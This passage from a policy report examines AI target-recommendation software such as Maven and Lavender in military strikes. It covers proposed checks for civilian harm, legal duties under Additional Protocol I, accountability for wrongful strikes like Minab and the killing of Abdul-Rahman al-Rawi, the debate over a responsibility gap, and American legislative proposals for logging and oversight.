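| How the harm happens | Proposed tool | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff concentrate on the target and miss people who arrive | An alert when new people appear nearby | Palantir has demonstrated a related tool |
| The site has changed since staff estimated the civilian harm | A comparison of old and new images | Maven has gained related checks, with no published results |
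| Staff lose a suspect's vehicle and follow another | An alert that the tracked vehicle is a different one | Proposal only |
| Staff overlook a red cross or red crescent | A search for protected symbols | Australian forces have run field experiments |

The argument is persuasive because many of these errors are failures of attention, and software does not get tired or fixate on one truck. The alert for new arrivals would have addressed a weakness in Kabul, where the cell failed to notice a child just before the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski examined that strike and concluded that several of their tools might have helped.

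This is still a paper exercise, because anyone who knows how a strike ended can choose a tool that fits it. A proper test would run the software on recordings of many past operations, including those that went well, and have analysts who did not know the outcomes use its alerts. The Australian experiments are closer to such a test, and Lewis and Ilachinski say the results showed that recognising symbols was useful. But they do not show that a detector prevents wrongful strikes in the field, and a symbol does not prove that a site is protected, since an armed group may be misusing it.

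Lewis and Ilachinski call their work a first step and doubt there is the will to go further. They did not see militaries trying to field equipment because it would protect civilians. Militaries bought precision weapons, the usual example of such equipment, to hit military targets more effectively.

### Software that searches for civilians

Palantir has since built tools for this purpose. Its Collateral Concern Check searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites within a distance of the proposed target that commanders choose. The search always uses the American military's No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. Commanders also choose any additional data and how many times to run the check. Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians in videos, news reports and social media posts, and the user accepts or rejects each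 finding.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a 2025 demonstration of these tools but does not report how many civilians they find or miss. The tools' value depends partly on their data, and Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the No Strike List can be out of date. Adding a current business directory could help, since the school in Minab appeared in one.

Staff can also be too reassured by an absence of alerts. Suppose unnoticed civilians are near 200 of 1,000 proposed targets. Software detects them in 140 cases and raises 80 false alerts, and staff cancel every strike with an alert. Of the 780 strikes that go ahead, 60 still endanger civilians, or about 8 percent, down from 20 percent without the software. But if the commander trusts the check enough to propose 3,400 targets instead of 1,000, about 204 strikes will endanger civilians, slightly more than the 200 without it.

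Supporters hope for faster approvals. David Deptula, a retired general who ran the early air campaign in Afghanistan, told the magazine that in 2015 approval for a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better information could shorten such delays. Lauren Spink of CIVIC also thinks AI could help militaries reduce civilian casualties, but she sees a tension between faster approvals and the time needed to assess who lives around a target. Deptula does not expect to use these tools in a war with China, where he foresees thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. If he is right, commanders would abandon the checks in the kind of war with the most strikes.

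### Automatic checks for changed sites

Change detection software, which compares old and new images, is probably the most practical of CNA's proposals. SCSP, an American technology policy group, calls the technology mature in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) and says intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to examine images. Lawfare makes a similar argument about Minab, blaming the Pentagon's process for selecting targets and saying the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm with AI.

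"Mature" here means that software can find differences from an earlier image. Someone must still decide whether a new wall encloses a playground or a vehicle park. The method also needs the earlier image to have been labelled correctly. It could detect that a barracks had become a school, but not that a school had been recorded as a barracks from the start.

The military could test how well these checks work without waiting for another strike. It could collect several hundred former military buildings now known to be in civilian use, mix them with buildings whose use has not changed, and run the software on all of them. Reviewers who did not know which were which could then examine the alerts. This would give a miss rate and a false alarm rate for the mistake that led to the Minab strike.

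## Who answers for a wrong target

Better checks on old data would prevent some wrong strikes, but not all. When a strike kills the wrong people, the state that ordered it has duties towards the victims, and individual officers may face punishment. In practice, a lot depends on whether anyone can prove what the planners knew and could have found out.

### Duties before and after a strike

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for buildings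 that normally serve civilians, such as schools.

The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts many of these rules as customary law, which binds all states. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the law, read strictly, forbids an attack on a working school whatever the attacker believed, whereas the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Such an attack can still be unlawful if officers skipped checks they could easily have made, because their belief would then hardly be reasonable.

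Britain's military manual applies the presumption of civilian status only when "substantial doubt" remains after an officer has assessed the information. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. American rules of engagement have often required "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. None of these rules expresses doubt as a percentage.

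Presidents have sometimes demanded more. For strikes outside active war zones, President Obama in 2013 required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. President Trump relaxed this standard in 2017, President Biden restored much of it in 2022, and CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had relaxed it again. The text of the current policy is secret. These policies did not cover full-scale wars such as the one with Iran.

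After a strike, a credible report of a serious violation triggers the duty to investigate, even if nobody has confirmed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement on the Minab strike, adds that a state responsible for a violation must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and prosecute its own forces where appropriate.

### Why a score cannot settle the legal question

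The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines a study of military decision support, which it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, with the ICRC's own observations. In those observations, the ICRC says that humans must make the legal determinations, and that technical indicators can never replace them. It gives the example of software that reports 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. An officer would still have to judge whether the attack would cause excessive harm to people nearby.

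A score like Lavender's is further from a legal finding, because resembling known members does not make a man a lawful target. A rank only shows how a candidate compares with the others, so someone would rank first even if everyone on the list were a civilian.

Suppose 90 percent of the people on a list are lawful targets. The law does not specify whether a one-in-ten chance of error counts as doubt under Article 50. But Article 57 will often decide the matter before that question arises, because it requires officers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The main legal objection to a 20-second check is that an officer who could learn more by spending half an hour on the file has not yet met that requirement.

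Commanders have to assess all the information available to them. The ICRC accepts that software can help, but it considers that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. It also warns about systems that merge several analyses into a single recommendation. People used to examine each step, but an officer using such a system decides only whether to trust it.

### What each party knew before Minab

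The strike on the school in Minab, which followed from an outdated database entry, shows how widely responsibility can spread:

| Who | What they knew or could have learned | What they did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who noticed changes in 2019 | The site no longer looked the same | Reported the change, apparently without effect |
| The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data | Its label for the building was years old | Could have corrected the label or marked it as expired |
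| Targeting officers and lawyers at Central Command | Public satellite images showed a school | Could have compared a recent image with the label |
| Senior commanders | Databases carried warnings that intelligence on Iran was badly out of date | Could have delayed strikes on unchecked sites |
| Palantir, which built Maven | Maven's output could be no better than the data behind it | Could have added earlier the checks it helped add afterwards |
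| The US government | An outdated map had contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 | Could have paid for a new database and more analysts |

Just Security calls this a systemic failure rather than an individual one, because a lawyer who relied on the agency's old label could not have found the error. But a systemic failure does not excuse everyone involved. The checks came one after another, so the missiles reached the school only because every check failed. An officer who could have stopped the strike is still responsible, even if someone else could have stopped it too.

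Punishing an individual requires more than showing that a strike was unlawful. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security concludes that a mistake about an old database entry falls well short of that standard. Human Rights Watch uses a broader definition, under which recklessness is enough.

This disagreement became more important after both organisations had written, when CNN reported that commanders had bypassed the warnings to save time. A general warning about old intelligence does not prove that a commander knew a particular building was a school, but ignoring the warning could still be reckless.

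Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the American military code, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and deliberately or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, so it would not cover a civilian official at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at Palantir.

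### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines create a deeper problem, in which nobody deserves the blame for certain harms. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and neither its makers nor its users can fully predict it.
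3. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added the premise that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that programmers are not to blame if they warned users that the weapon might choose badly, and that it is unfair to blame commanders for a choice their orders did not determine. He also argued that punishing a machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

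The argument is much weaker for software that proposes targets, because a person still decides whether to attack. An officer may be unable to predict which names Lavender will produce, but can refuse to approve a name without further evidence. Commanders are likewise responsible if they bomb a house on an informer's unchecked tip, even though they cannot know what the informer is thinking.

An officer has a better excuse if superiors have ordered staff to accept the list and the officer cannot see the evidence. Responsibility then moves up to whoever gave the order. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army approved the use of Lavender's list after a check found about one error in ten, so the people who approved it could predict roughly how many names would be wrong, but not which ones.

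This defence is even weaker for states. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A victim does not have to identify the officer or the line of code that caused the mistake.

Matthias's argument still has some force in criminal law. A hidden flaw could cause software to mark an innocent man as a target, and a careful officer might find that all the other evidence fitted. Nobody would deserve punishment, but the same can happen when officers work from paper files. More often, someone probably was careless but outsiders cannot prove it. The ICRC likewise warns that how these systems work and how people use them may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible.

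### Blaming the last person in the chain

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, that people will blame someone who had little control. Elish compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control room had given them misleading information.

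An officer who approves names from a list is in a similar position. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Airwars, said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An inquiry that looked only at who approved a strike would identify him but miss the superiors who lowered the threshold, set the pace and decided that 20 seconds was enough for each approval.

The record of earlier American mistakes supports Elish only in part. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The military disciplined 16 people over the attack on the hospital in Kunduz but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the Kabul strike. So junior and mid-level staff sometimes took the blame, but often the organisation acknowledged a mistake and punished nobody.

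### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), part of a joint investigation with Airwars, reports that a missile destroyed a car next to him and killed him.

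Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets that night. The military eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes. Airwars identified him as al-Rawi and asked whether AI had caused the error.

Central Command first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. It then said it could not tell whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If investigators could not tell which strikes had used Maven, they would have found "no indication" of it whether or not it was used, so their finding is very weak evidence that AI played no part.

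Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concluded that the military was not keeping the records it would need to trace the intelligence behind a strike. A less damaging explanation is that the records exist but the spokesperson could not see them or match them to Moore's remark. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. Even if someone recorded the use of Maven, the officials who investigate deaths do not seem to check those records.

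Recording it should be feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that it had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. Staff could copy that notice into the target's electronic folder, where it would stay through approval, the strike and any inquiry.

AI may have had nothing to do with the mistake. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so Maven could have identified the car correctly while staff failed to see him, or he could have walked up to it too late. Central Command said it had found no errors in the vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, and that its forces had followed the rules of engagement. The investigation of the El Buur strike had also found that the rules of engagement were followed.

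His family received a two-line letter of condolence dated January 2025. They say the United States paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

### Secret inquiries and the Zaidan and Kareem lawsuit

The military has not published its investigation of al-Rawi's death, and families can rarely force disclosure by suing. American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not over combat in wartime or events in a foreign country.

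In 2017 two journalists sued in federal court in Washington to make the government take them off what they believed was a kill list. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief whose phone SKYNET had scored highly, relied on the SKYNET slides. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from rebel-held Syria, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in the summer of 2016.

In June 2018 the judge dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real injury that the court can remedy. The slides indicated that he was on a terrorist watch list, but the judge did not think this made it plausible that he was on a kill list. Kareem's case continued because the Constitution entitles an American citizen to due process before the government kills him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could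 harm national security. In September 2019 the judge dismissed Kareem's case too.

An appeals court ordered Kareem's case dismissed in January 2021 for a different reason. Many armed forces were fighting in that part of Syria, and he had not plausibly alleged that the United States was behind the strikes. Later that year, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. No court decided whether evidence such as a phone score could justify putting someone on a kill list.

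The appeals court's reasoning is understandable, since a reporter in a war zone could come under fire for many reasons. But it leaves people in Kareem's position with almost no chance of success. They must plausibly show that the government chose them as targets before a court will consider the claim, and the government holds the evidence. Even a plaintiff who met that requirement could lose because of the state secrets privilege, as Kareem did in the lower court.

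### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers target-proposing software

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The directive mostly does not cover software that proposes targets to a human. It applies to weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons mentions finding possible targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking those already selected. A missile launcher that highlights targets on its own screen is therefore covered, although semi-autonomous weapons generally do not need the senior review. A headquarters platform that produces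 a target list for many different weapons does not fit the definition well. Someone could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system when it also sends the strike order, but that would be a new reading of the policy.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that extending the directive to planning and target selection would be a "big change". He says older planning methods had built-in checks because many specialists worked on each plan, while it is almost impossible to work out how an AI system reached its decision. Retired general Bill Bender also supports congressional oversight, but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

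*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the presidential memorandum ordering an update of the directive called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording is about obedience to commanders and does not necessarily require anyone to check a recommended target.

### What suppliers can refuse

Companies can restrict what the military does with their products, but the best-known restrictions, Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, would not have applied to target lists. After a dispute over those limits, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. The reported work of Anthropic's model Claude in Maven during the war with Iran fell outside both limits because humans approved the strikes.

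OpenAI agreed to supply its technology for classified work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal on 6 March, warning that it could lead to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Companies can also drop voluntary limits. After leaving Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

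The Pentagon can reasonably object that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the country fights. The objection would be stronger if Congress had written its own rules. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Senator Mark Kelly telling defence officials that Congress had not set "any kind of clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations. Congressman Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a human was involved in military strikes.

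American courts have protected suppliers from victims' claims. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's air defence system. An appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992. A separate Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), shields a contractor from claims about a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

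The disclosure condition gives a supplier a reason to tell the military about known error rates. The other conditions are harder to apply to a model that a company retrains often, because an official may have approved a version that behaved differently. A supplier knows its software's general weaknesses much better than its customers do, but it may never see the file on a particular building. It therefore makes sense to hold the supplier responsible for testing and warnings, and the military for each target.

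### What Congress has enacted and proposed

No American law in force in early December 2026 set specific rules for software that proposes targets. The closest is a provision of the 2026 defence act, described by Basumallik and colleagues, that requires the Pentagon to assess by January 2028 every major AI system it uses. The definition covers systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year. Maven has far more users than that and should qualify. But Congress set no minimum performance, so the Pentagon will decide what counts as good enough. Another provision requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, but this helps little with software that the directive does not cover.

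Both chambers proposed more for the 2027 act, and the House version would directly address the gap in the directive. A subcommittee's draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* required new policy within a year for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. The draft named target development and the matching of weapons to targets, and required the policy to cover auditability, traceability and accountability. It left the standards to the Pentagon. A later House version, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, added procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

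The Senate committee's draft was more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and let operators intervene. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request had proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

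Outside pressure continued in June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation warned the committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law did not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. The commission can draw attention to a problem but cannot write legislation.

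On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the 2027 act, which still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final provisions might differ substantially from the drafts.

International rules on AI leave much the same gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI is not binding. The law of war binds armed forces whatever software they use, but it does not require them to record its use.

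### Logs, published inquiries and compensation

With a log, the question about al-Rawi would have been answerable within minutes. For each target, the log would need to record the software version, any score and the threshold in force, the age of the underlying evidence, what the approving officer opened and for how long, and who overrode a warning. This is very little data, even for 13,000 targets.

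A log that recorded only the officer's actions could make Elish's problem worse, since it would show that he kept the file open for 20 seconds but not that a superior had ordered a faster pace. The log should also record changes to thresholds, daily target quotas and staffing. If only the military can read it, it will help the next commander more than the victims.

Publishing an inquiry lets families and lawmakers challenge its findings. The military released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on the Kunduz attack, so it can remove at least some secrets without withholding everything. The risk of showing an enemy how American forces find their targets could justify hiding a sensor's range or an informer's name, but hardly the fact that nobody had updated a database entry for a school.

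A government can pay compensation without proof that anyone was at fault or that AI played any part. In 1996, nearly eight years after the airliner was shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability. After Kunduz, American officials offered about $6,000 for each death. A 2019 law allows the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such voluntary payments worldwide. Spending the full annual amount on Minab would provide about $19,000 for each of the roughly 157 people killed.

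Compensation cannot replace logs or inquiries, because paying a family does not correct the errors in a database. It also depends on the military accepting that it killed a civilian. Al-Rawi's family had that acceptance in writing and still received nothing. The families of men killed on the boats in the Caribbean face a government that says none of the men were civilians.
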